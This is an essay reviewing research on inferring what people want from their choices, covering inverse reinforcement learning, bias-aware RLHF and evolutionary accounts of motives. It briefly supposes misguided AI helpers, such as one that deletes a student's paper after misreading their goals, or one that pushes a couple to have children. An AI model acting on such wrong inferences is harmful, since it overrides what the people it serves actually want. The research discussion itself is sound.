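- $\pi^*$ is the person's real policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the observer's model predicts for someone with the true reward.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices. It is zero if the model gives every action the right probability. The right side averages it over the situations the person gets into.
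- *c* is a positive number that is larger when changing θ has a sharper effect on how well the model fits.

The condition means that if raising θ has made someone less likely to take an action, raising it further can't make them more likely to take it. For example, if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose vanilla less often, making it even more rewarding shouldn't make them choose vanilla more often. This seems natural for tastes, but Hong and colleagues found a small grid where the condition fails. The best move from the centre is up when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

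A small error in the model of the person can lead to only a small error in the inferred objective. If the observer fixes β at 0.30 instead of 0.35, they infer from the actor's first set of choices that prestige is worth 10.6 instead of 10.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the effect of particular mistakes, including a wrong discount factor, but these can be too loose to be useful. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula guarantees only that the divergence is no more than 500. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the errors are small in practice.

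In the first set of experiments, simulated people crossed a grid to reach a goal, avoiding lava on the way. They could also stop early at a place worth 1. The ground was slippery, so 30 percent of moves went in the wrong direction. The observer knew everything about the rewards except the value of the goal, which was 3. Some people underestimated the risk of slipping, so they headed for the goal even when it was too dangerous. Others gave too little weight to the future and stopped early. As these biases became stronger, the observer's model of the person became less accurate, and so did its estimate of the goal's value, but small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the estimate.

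Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. The results were similar for simulated players who misunderstood the physics or had not finished learning the game.

Ten real people also played. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were skilled could infer the wrong position for the landing pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players, then gradually changed the observer's model from a nearly perfect player into this program. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved.

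This is encouraging, but the task was easy in that the observer was looking for a single number and already knew that the players wanted to land on the pad. Also, the program that imitated the players only approximated them, and an observer outside a laboratory can't improve a model by mixing in the right answer.

### Why one team is more worried than the other

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning may be unable to guarantee accurate results with any realistic model. They disagree partly because they measure errors differently, as two examples with the actor show:

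| What she wants | What the observer infers | Squared distance | Skalse and Abate's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of pay is worth 1, prestige is worth 10 | A unit of pay is worth 0.35, prestige is worth 3.5 | About 43 | 0 |
| The stage role is better by 0.01 | The advertisement is better by 0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |

By Hong and colleagues' measure, the error is large in the first row, where the observer ranks every job correctly, and almost zero in the second, where the observer ranks the two jobs in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance for these reasons. They want a distance that is small only when a helper could safely act on the inferred reward function.

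Their own measure can also exaggerate how much an error matters. The actor in the second row hardly cares which job she gets, so she would lose almost nothing if a helper chose the wrong one. The same problem affects another of their theorems, which shows that if similar rewards always lead to similar behaviour, a tiny change in the behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. With a β of 0.35, the actor in the second row would take the stage role 50.09 percent of the time. If the observer measured this as 49.91 percent, the inferred reward would have the largest possible error on their measure.

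Skalse and Abate reply that the problem remains even if the observer considers only reward functions of a certain overall size. But a person may receive nearly all of a large reward whatever they do, with only a tiny part depending on their choices. That person is nearly indifferent too, so the theorem is less alarming than it first appears.

The teams also make different assumptions about what the observer already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of numbers best fits the person's behaviour. They admit this is a strong assumption, made to separate ambiguity from the effects of a wrong model. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and usually many fit. This difference explains why the teams reach opposite conclusions about discounting. In the grid experiments, the observer could change only the value of the goal, so it could not consider explanations like the investment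 in training. Skalse and Abate also object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown it to hold in typical cases.

How much an observer should worry about a wrong model of the person therefore depends on the task. Someone choosing a driving route probably cares about a few known things, such as time and distance, so Hong and colleagues' results are a reasonable guide. When someone chooses a career, the observer knows much less about what could matter and when the benefits will come. Skalse and Abate's results are a serious warning that the error could be large in such cases, but they don't show how large it usually is.

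### Mistakes that make a person easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer can learn more from people who make mistakes than from people who never do, if the observer understands the mistakes.

If the actor always chose perfectly, she would take the stage role over an advertisement that paid 6 more whether prestige was worth 7 to her or 20, so the observer would learn only that it was worth more than 6. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with a β of 0.35, she takes the stage role 59 percent of the time in the first case and 99 percent in the second. The observer can therefore estimate how much she values prestige from how often she mistakenly chooses the advertisement. Chan and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much more informative Boltzmann-rational behaviour can be than perfect choice.

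Systematic mistakes can also help an observer infer what a person wants. In one example, a driver with good foresight merges the same way whether or not they like to go fast, so the observer can't learn which they prefer. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so the observer can tell.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, because nobody can be sure what a real person's reward function is. They created 20 random environments and gave the observer 64 possible reward functions to choose from. The simulated people had various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and a tendency to misjudge how much control they had. The observer knew which bias each person had and how strong it was.

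After 30 steps, the observer had learned more from biased people than from perfect choosers for every type of bias except one based on prospect theory. But Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its most helpful strength, and at many other strengths the bias made the observer's task harder. The observer learned most from optimists, followed by people who underestimated their control over events and acted almost as if every outcome were equally likely.

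An observer who treated biased people as just noisy did much worse, and sometimes would have done better to ignore their behaviour. With 64 equally likely reward functions, an observer who has seen nothing gives the right one a probability of 1 in 64. An observer with a bad model can become so confident in a wrong answer that it gives the right one a probability below 1 in 64. This also happened to the observer who watched Alice put off her paper and became almost sure that she didn't care about it.

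Observers can avoid this without describing a bias perfectly. Chan and colleagues found evidence that an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong could still do better than one who assumed random noise. Steinhardt and Evans's second observer similarly allowed for hyperbolic discounting without knowing its strength.

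## Whether goals and errors can be learned together

Chan and colleagues told their simulated observer which bias each person had. Real observers must infer people's errors and goals from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible without assumptions, so researchers have looked for assumptions weak enough to be true of people but strong enough to help.

### Choosing from a short list of errors

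One approach is to model a few well-known errors and use Bayes' theorem to compare combinations of goals and errors. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, using simulated people who walk around a neighbourhood and choose where to eat. Some, called *naive*, don't foresee giving in to temptation. Others, called *sophisticated*, do foresee it and may take a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop.

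Suppose a woman walks past a doughnut shop near her home and heads for a vegetarian café. Just before the café she comes to another branch of the doughnut shop, goes in and buys a doughnut. Here are four explanations, with invented probabilities that each would produce this walk:

| Where she would rather eat | Error | Probability of this walk |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shop | None | 2% |
| Café | None | 2% |
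| Doughnut shop | Naive about temptation | 2% |
| Café | Naive about temptation | 60% |

If the four explanations seemed equally likely at the start, the last one now has a probability of 91 percent. The observer has learned from a single walk both that she would rather eat at the café and that she is bad at resisting doughnuts. An observer who assumed that she made no errors would have only two explanations to choose from, both of them poor.

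When Evans and his colleagues asked people to interpret choices like these, the participants also explained them by systematic errors. But the table leaves out the possibility that a woman takes the same route on purpose because she enjoys a walk before her doughnut.

An observer with the wrong list of human errors can do worse than one with no list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helper that believed this could delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

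### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to infer what people want without a list of possible errors. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what someone would do under any reward function. Once the network can do this, a program can adjust a guessed reward function until the predictions match what the person did.

They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions:

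- *Some goals are known.* The network learned how a person plans from 7,000 tasks in which the observer knew the reward function. The program then inferred the reward functions in 1,000 others.
- *The person is nearly competent.* The network first learned to imitate a perfect chooser in 7,000 simulated tasks. The program then adjusted the planner and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks.

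The tasks took place on random 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated person chose perfectly and five were biased. Of the biased ones, one was naive about temptation, one was sophisticated about it, one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each of the six also had a version that made random mistakes, which gave 12 kinds of people.

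To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned perfectly for the inferred reward function and measured how much of the best possible true reward this earned:

| What the program assumed | Average for all 12 kinds | Naive people who also slip |
|---|---|---|
| The person chooses perfectly | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Some goals are known | 89.5% | 98.5% |
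| The person is nearly competent | 86.4% | 75.8% |
| Neither further assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than assuming the Boltzmann rule. The impossibility proof would lead us to expect the result in the bottom row, since nothing required the planner to be competent.

That useless version also predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grid, it predicted 72 percent of a perfect chooser's moves, while the version that assumed near-competence predicted 64 percent. Anyone who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have chosen one that learned nothing about what people wanted, as Christiano feared.

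Shah and colleagues were cautious about their gains because a neural network plans imprecisely. When the person chose perfectly, a program with an exact planner earned 98 percent of the possible reward, while the versions with a learned planner earned less than 90. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases.

Their detailed results support this only for people who don't make random slips. An exact planner designed for perfect choosers earned 96 percent for naive people, better than either learned planner. But for unbiased people who slipped at random, it earned only 9 percent, while the learned planners earned 91 percent. An exact planner is therefore a safe choice only if the observer already knows roughly how noisy the person's choices are.

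The assumption that people plan alike in similar tasks is a bigger worry. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different rules of thumb for different kinds of problems. Learning a planner this way also takes thousands of tasks, and the young man in the earlier examples will choose a career only a few times.

### Beliefs and preferences

Many errors are false beliefs, and economists have studied how far an observer can separate what people believe from what they want by looking at their choices. Rawat and Rust show how many unknowns the observer faces. If a person can be in ten situations, with two possible actions in each, a full record of their behaviour contains only ten independent numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each situation. To explain that record, the observer needs to infer 211 numbers: ten for the rewards, even after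 fixing the reward of one action in each situation, 200 for what the person believes each action leads to, and one for the discount factor.

Suppose failure would be worth nothing to the young man, and his choices show that the venture is worth 35 to him. He may think it has a 35 percent chance of success and value success at 100, or he may think it has a 70 percent chance and value success at 50. Both explanations predict the same choice between the venture and any job.

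Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, an assumption they call *rational expectations*. If the true chance of success is 35 percent, success must then be worth 100 to him. The economists who studied tennis players did the reverse and assumed that the objective was known. Some recent methods don't estimate beliefs and instead work directly from records of what happened after each action. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume that people's expectations matched the records.

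Inferring rewards also requires an assumption about the rewards themselves. Economists often suppose that they know the reward of one action in every situation and measure the others against it. In a study of people reading serial fiction online, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. If this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit everyone's choices perfectly while getting their rewards wrong.

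Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover someone's rewards, apart from a constant, by watching them in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Suppose the observer offers the young man a choice between a job worth 30 to him and a new venture that succeeds only if a coin lands heads. If he values success at 100, the venture is worth 50 to him and he will choose it. If he values success at 50, the venture is worth 25 and he will take the job. The test works only if he believes that the coin is fair.

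An observer may not need to fully separate people's goals from their errors, because some predictions about how people will respond to a change are the same under every explanation that fits their choices. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on whether people choose badly because they have irrational beliefs or because they can't work out the best choice.

### Inferring a bad memory

Forgetting can cause false beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who searches several unlikely places for a lost phone. The search looks foolish to an observer who knows where the phone is, but it may be sensible for someone who has forgotten.

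The simulated people walk through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm to take, so they have to look at it and remember it until they reach the turn. At every step, each memory of the object has some chance of disappearing. With a perfect memory, people look once and go straight to the correct arm. When the chance of forgetting is 40 percent, they stay longer to get more looks. At 70 percent they tend to go back and check, and at 100 percent they guess without looking.

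Lingering makes sense for a forgetful person. With a 40 percent chance of forgetting at each step, the memory of a single look survives a three-step walk only 22 percent of the time. If the person looks three times, at least one memory survives 52 percent of the time, ignoring the time the extra looks take.

To infer how forgetful someone is, the program considers 11 possible rates of forgetting, from 0 to 100 percent. For each rate, it keeps guesses about what the person currently remembers. After each move, it gives more weight to the rates and memories that made the move likely. The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90 percent within 45 steps and was below one percentage point after 100.

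Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind people of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It learned to do neither for people with good memories, to remind people who were moderately forgetful, and to give directions to those who would forget a reminder immediately.

This is a clear success, but Zhu and colleagues gave the program a lot of help. It knew the maze, how memories fail and the person's goal, so it had to infer only the size of one error. If the goal were also unknown, someone who kept returning to the room might be forgetful or might just like looking at the object. The assistant's reminders could help separate these explanations, since a forgetful person has less reason to go back after a reminder, while someone who likes the object will go back anyway. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, and had no human participants.

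### People who are still finding out what they like

People may also choose badly because they haven't yet learned what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that assumes the early choices reflect what this person likes best will infer the wrong preferences.

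If this person settles on thrillers and never watches anything else, the system can't find out how they rank the rest. It can learn more from someone who follows the Boltzmann rule, because they will keep choosing other films now and then. The paper's method counts how often the person has picked each option and then treats those counts as if the person had known their tastes all along:

$$\hat R(a) - \hat R(b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{N(a)}{N(b)}$$

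Here $N(a)$ is the number of times the person has chosen option *a*, and $\hat R(a)$ is the estimated reward.

Suppose someone watches ten thrillers and ten comedies while exploring, then picks thrillers 80 percent of the time. If β is 1, thrillers are worth 1.39 units more to them than comedies. After 40 films, the method typically estimates this difference as 0.62, because half of its data comes from the exploring. After 200 films the estimate is about 1.21, and after 2,000 it is about 1.37. The paper proves that the average error shrinks in this way as long as the person's own mistakes about their tastes fade quickly enough.

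These are theorems, and the paper doesn't test them on people. The method also requires a known β that stays the same while the person learns. If someone becomes more decisive as well as better informed, the method would overestimate how much they like thrillers.

### Asking about what the choices left open

An observer who can't settle a question by watching may be able to ask. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that learns a task from a few demonstrations. A person who shows it how to carry a cup of coffee might carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The robot might then conclude that the cup's distance from people doesn't matter.

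Merker and colleagues sort the features of the task into three groups and treat each differently before the robot asks anything:

- If the demonstrations were consistent about a feature, such as distance from the laptop, the robot keeps what it learned.
- If the person seems to have neglected a feature that matters, the robot discards what it learned about that feature and starts again.
- If a feature seems irrelevant, such as distance from an apple on the table, the robot assumes that its importance is close to zero.

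The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which they prefer. It chooses the pair whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose it assigns a 50 percent probability to the person wanting the cup kept away from people. If it expects a correct answer 95 percent of the time, a question about this preference provides about 0.7 bits of information. If the two movements are so alike that it expects a correct answer only 73 percent of the time, the question provides 0.16 bits. If it is already certain of the preference, the question provides no information.

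After five questions in simulations, this robot earned 13 percent more reward than one using the standard method, and after ten it earned 11 percent more. Merker and colleagues then tested 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. The robot learned more when it started from the corrected beliefs, and also when it told people which feature it was unsure about. Doing both helped more than the two separate gains combined.

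Telling people what to focus on made the questions easier, but one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the others, and another liked weighing them all. The simulations showed a similar drawback. When only one feature was in doubt, answers about that feature helped at first, but the robot's performance later declined because it learned nothing about how to trade that feature off against the rest. Infante and colleagues thought people were least likely to have settled preferences about trade-offs of this kind.

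The study shows that well-chosen questions can recover a goal, but Merker and colleagues had told the participants what the goal was and told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected. Outside the study, the robot has to infer the neglected feature, and it relies partly on a language model to decide which features are irrelevant. Someone who doesn't mind how close the cup gets to people may give the same demonstration as someone who forgot to think about it. Whether the robot asks then depends partly on which features the language model classifies as relevant to carrying coffee.

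### What language models assume about people

If language models are to decide what matters to people or which of their choices are mistakes, we need to know how rational the models assume people are. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 with a large set of real human decisions.

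The models overestimated how rationally people behave, both when predicting people's choices and when simulating them. Their answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people pick the option with the highest average payoff. For example, this theory wrongly predicts that most people will turn down the sure $240 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, because the gamble is worth $250 on average.

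Liu and colleagues also compared the models' inferences with data from a psychological experiment in which people inferred what others wanted from their choices. The two sets of inferences were highly correlated. Liu and colleagues explain that people, too, tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their actions. The models seem to have learned how people think others behave, rather than how people actually behave.

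A language model can therefore agree closely with human judges and still be wrong about the person whose choices it is interpreting. This weakens the case for using agreement with people as the test of whether a model can correctly infer what someone wants. Newer models have replaced all five in the study and may make different assumptions, so a developer would need to repeat both comparisons on the model they plan to use.

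### Trusting some ratings less than others

The people who rate language models' answers also make systematic mistakes. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model trained on ratings that contain this mistake learns to make it too.

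*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes giving each rating its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The formula for β is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k\,(c - D))}$$

where *c* is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. Suppose *k* is 10 and *c* is 0.5. A choice with a 10 percent probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90 percent probability gets 0.02. The program learns almost nothing from a choice whose β is close to zero.

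The judge assesses both the question and the answer the rater chose. A rater with statistical training who answers the Linda question correctly therefore keeps a high β, even though the question tends to mislead people.

The main test used about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. For each one, the researchers paired the least biased answer with the most biased and made up ratings that usually favoured the biased one. Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42 percent of the time. Afterwards, its score depended on how β was set:

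| Share of ratings that favoured the biased answer | Score with β fixed at 1 | Score with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three quarters | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five sixths | 1.8% | 53.5% |

These are large gains, and the model did about as well as before on a separate test of truthfulness. But the gains depended on how well the judge could identify each type of bias. When it identified a type more than 85 percent of the time, scores for that type rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which it did little better than guessing, scores rose by at most one point.

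The researchers also used known answers to set up the method. They corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias, and chose *k* and *c* by checking how well the results separated unbiased answers from biased ones. This is a version of Shah and colleagues' assumption that the observer knows some of the goals. Since the researchers created the ratings themselves, the test doesn't show how often a judge would wrongly label real raters as biased.

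Lowering β also wastes information, because it treats a biased rater's choices as random when they are predictable. Kőszegi and Rabin's observer learned that a woman preferred oranges to apples by working out how the gambler's fallacy had affected her bets. An observer who only set her β close to zero would have ignored those bets and not learned which fruit she preferred.

### When the bias is something the person wants

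The method could do harm if the judge mistakes a want for a bias. Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to a student who is halfway through a degree and no longer enjoys it. One reply advises finishing and the other advises leaving, and 75 raters prefer the advice to finish. The judge suspects the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something only because of what one has already put into it. But perhaps these raters think that finishing what one starts is worthwhile in itself.

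With β fixed at 1, the program would estimate that the advice to finish is better by 1.1 units. Suppose instead that the judge assigns a 90 percent probability of bias to each rater who preferred finishing and 10 percent to each of the others. With the same *k* and *c* as before, the 75 raters who preferred finishing have little effect on the estimate, and the other 25 look almost unanimous. The program then estimates that the advice to leave is better by about 3.6 units.

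In the Linda case, we want this reversal because the majority is wrong. The ratings don't distinguish the two cases, so the difference comes entirely from the judge's view of what counts as a mistake. A judge that expects people to maximise their average payoff may label a choice a mistake whenever the person cares about anything else.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* acknowledges the danger of paternalism but argues that its method reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for errors of logic and probability, such as the one about Linda, because no plausible goal makes the answer right. It is less convincing for the sunk cost fallacy or loss aversion. Psychologists have shown that people depart from a standard theory of choice in those cases, but people may have a reason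 to do so.

Developers could check by explaining the suspected error to a sample of raters and letting them choose again, much as Savage reconsidered Allais's gambles. Someone who understands the error in the Linda problem will probably change their answer. If a rater agrees that the money and time already spent are gone but still recommends finishing the degree, the developers have a reason to raise β again. Some raters will change their answers just to please whoever is asking, so the explanation should make it equally easy to keep the first choice.

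## Whether there is one objective to find, and which to serve

An observer can explain a choice completely and still not know how to help the person who made it. Suppose a man pays $70,000 for a car when a $30,000 one would have met his practical needs. He says he wanted comfort, but careful tests show that he mostly wanted to impress his neighbours. He has that motive because ancestors who impressed their neighbours attracted more partners and left more children.

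All three explanations can be true at once, but they would lead a helper, such as a friend or an AI assistant, to do different things the next time he needs a car:

| What the helper serves | What the helper does |
|---|---|
| The comfort he says he wants | Finds a cheaper car with equally good seats |
| The status he is really after | Finds whatever will impress his neighbours most for the money |
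| What he would endorse on reflection | Tells him all of this and sees what he wants then |
| The reproductive function of his motive | Ignores the car and urges him to have more children |

### What he says he wants

The best argument for serving his stated aim is that he can check whether the helper has done what he asked. A helper that tries to infer his real motives may guess wrong, and he will find it hard to argue with one that claims to know them better than he does. His stated aim may also be partly true, since a man who wants to impress his neighbours can still want a good seat.

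However, people often don't say what they really want. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example of Netflix, which collected customers' ratings of films but found their viewing behaviour more useful for its business. This suggests that the ratings left something out, though it doesn't show that viewing is a better guide to what is good for customers. Similarly, if the man keeps finding fault with cheaper cars that are just as comfortable, he wants something he hasn't mentioned.

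The stated aim can matter even when it isn't the main motive. He may want a reason for buying the car that doesn't sound like showing off, because neighbours are less impressed by someone who is obviously trying to impress them. A helper that openly recommended the most enviable car would spoil the effect.

### The motive that drives the choice

Simler and Hanson (2017), in *The Elephant in the Brain*, argue that people often act on motives they don't acknowledge, and that institutions such as charities and hospitals "serve covert agendas alongside their official ones". They hope that an accurate diagnosis will help people finally reform these institutions. Hidden motives should be taken seriously because a reform that serves only an institution's official purpose may take away something else that people were getting from it, and they will resist. Similarly, a helper that knows about the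 man's interest in status can understand why he rejects sensible cars, and may find a cheaper one that his neighbours would admire as much.

The helper first has to be right about the motive. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson explains that motives lie at different distances from a choice, and that the book concentrates on distant ones, which he traces to genetic and cultural evolution. Such an explanation doesn't show what a particular buyer wants. The Dutch lottery study found that people spend more on cars when their neighbours win, but experiments linking showy spending to thoughts of romance failed to replicate.

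Even if the helper is right, a motive can be strong without being something the person values. A craving can drive an addict to take a drug he wishes he had never tried. An employer may reject applicants out of a prejudice she would be ashamed of if she noticed it. The man's interest in status might be like these, or he might cheerfully admit it to a close friend and hide it only from the neighbours. The helper needs to know which, but can't tell from the strength of the motive.

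### Not everyone can come first

Behavioral Scientist's essay points out that people want relative rank, so making everyone richer doesn't satisfy that desire. One person can become more comfortable without making anyone else less so, but can't rise in rank unless someone else falls.

Suppose two neighbours each have a helper that looks after their status. Being ahead is worth 5 units and being behind is worth −5. The expensive car costs 3 units more than the plain one. The table shows how the man fares.

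| | Neighbour buys plain car | Neighbour buys expensive car |
|---|---|---|
| He buys plain car | 0 | −5 |
| He buys expensive car | +2 | −3 |

The man is better off with the expensive car whatever the neighbour does, so his helper recommends it. The neighbour's helper reasons the same way. Both men end up at −3, level with each other and poorer than if neither had asked for help. A single helper advising both could suggest that they stick to plain cars, but it couldn't put each man ahead of the other.

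The conflict is milder if people care about different things. One man can take pride in his car and another in his garden, and each may think he is winning. A helper could encourage these differences, but it would then be changing what people compete over as well as serving the wants they started with.

### What he would endorse on reflection

Another answer is to serve what the man would want if he were better informed and had thought about it. *Should Irrational Preferences Count?*, by the economist David Friedman, gives an example that supports this. Someone slips cyanide into a man's wine, and the man says he wants to drink it. Nobody would conclude that drinking it is good for him.

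Friedman raises the case because he is less sure about the endowment effect, which makes people value a mug more once they own it. He thinks this evolved because people who fought hard for their possessions could protect them in a world without police. Should economists count a preference that exists because it once helped other people to reproduce? Friedman is tempted to say "obviously yes", although the wine case makes him hesitate. But the man would put down his glass if he heard about the cyanide, while the mug's owner would probably still want the mug after hearing Friedman's explanation of the endowment effect. A helper that serves informed preferences can therefore take away the wine but let the owner keep the mug.

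The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for all of humanity, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on the wishes that converged. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay that looks for a replacement, objects that nobody knows whether this process would produce a single answer, or any answer at all.

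Reflection is easier when it concerns one man and one car. The helper can tell him that the cheaper seats are just as good, that he seems to care what the neighbours think, and that they may respond by buying better cars themselves. If he laughs and says he likes being admired, the helper has good reason to treat status as one of his goals. If he is embarrassed, he may decide to keep the $40,000. But he may give a different answer next week without learning anything new. In that case, he may have no settled preference for reflection to reveal, as critics of the "inner rational agent" would expect.

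### The evolved function

Hardly anyone wants a helper to serve the function for which a motive evolved. Christiano wrote that reproductive success "isn't the answer we are looking for". Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about explaining biases as efficient uses of limited brainpower in our ancestors' environment. They say that inferring people's goals from such explanations would require assuming that those goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is "certainly not the case".

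The taste for sugar has outlasted the scarcity that made it useful, and it can now lead to diabetes. A helper that served evolutionary function might hide the cake, and so might one that served a person's health, so the two are easy to confuse. But if a healthy couple had decided not to have children, only the helper that served evolutionary function would try to change their minds.

Expensive cars may be a similar case. According to Behavioral Scientist's essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggests in his book *Spent* that people buy showy things to advertise traits such as intelligence, and that they would do better to display those traits directly, through humour and conversation. This is useful advice for a man who buys a car because he wants a partner. But if he just wants the neighbours to admire his car, being funnier won't satisfy that motive, even though it would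 serve the motive's function.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defends a more plausible role for evolution. It defines human values as the preferences that people evolved to have, such as liking parks, honesty and freedom within limits. It proposes that AI systems learn these preferences by advancing evolutionary psychology, not that they maximise anyone's reproduction. Researchers could then study human values without first settling the philosophy of ethics. This approach would also help them predict errors, because evolved tastes are most likely to misfire where life has changed most since they evolved.

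The proposal has trouble when a taste does misfire. Should an AI respect people's love of sugar, or the tastes they would have if they had evolved among supermarkets? The essay accepts that evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. It falls back on something like Yudkowsky's idea, in which the AI discusses with people what they would want if they knew more and were "more evolved". It also mentions inventing better weight-loss drugs, so people could keep the taste without the harm. Evolutionary psychology can therefore help an AI work out what people like and why, but people still have to decide which of their likes to keep.

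One commenter objected that evolved values conflict and include tribal loyalty and a desire for dominance. The essay's author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share and leaves the rest open. This doesn't help much with the car, because most people want status and most want fairness, and the definition doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. The author also admits that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible but untested stories.

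### Does an evolutionary origin discredit a motive?

Some philosophers instead use evolution to cast doubt on people's values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain these *evolutionary debunking arguments* with an example. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If natural selection gave people their values because those values helped them reproduce, whether or not they were correct, perhaps people have no good reason to hold them either.

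If the car buyer believes that people with higher status matter more, a debunking argument could reasonably make him doubt it. But he may have no such belief and simply enjoy being admired, as he enjoys sugar. Enjoying something isn't a claim about the world, so there is no belief for the argument to undermine. Dale and Saad make the related point that nobody tries to debunk etiquette this way, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are.

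They warn that the arguments are still relevant to an AI that serves people's preferences, because people may want to take the origins of their values into account. If the man would care less about status after learning why he wants it, a helper that serves his informed preferences has to consider the argument, whether or not the argument is sound.

Debunking arguments also vary in how many values they threaten. Some target particular values, as when Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine self-interest but not concern for everyone's good. Others, such as those of Richard Joyce and Sharon Street, target moral values in general. If one of these broader arguments succeeded, it wouldn't give the man a reason to replace status with something nobler, because it would discredit the nobler value too.

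Dale and Saad think that powerful AI systems should err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because a bad response could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. For example, some philosophers trace favouritism towards our own species to tribal instincts. A system that learned to reject this favouritism might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a group of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. An argument that misled one of them would then usually lead to inaction, which people could correct. Dale and Saad accept that this arrangement is poor where inaction is dangerous, as in driving on a highway.

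### There may be no single objective

All these answers assume that the helper could find one objective and serve it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this misunderstands what preferences are. A preference only ranks two options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People usually have several reasons, which they express with richer ideas such as beauty, health or honesty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps: people *evaluate* each option by several values, *commensurate* those values (weigh them against one another where they can), and then *decide*.

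Suppose the man scores two cars out of 10, and his weights depend on where he is:

| | Comfort | Status | Thrift | Total in the showroom | Total at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive car | 7 | 9 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Plain car | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| *Weight in the showroom* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | |
| *Weight at home* | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | |

Suppose a man prefers an expensive car when he is in the showroom and a plain one when he is at his kitchen table, though his values are the same in both places and he is not mistaken about either car. A helper that asks whether he "really" wants status or thrift assumes that one of his two ways of weighing them is the true one. Perhaps neither is, and he has no preference between the cars until he thinks it through and forms one.

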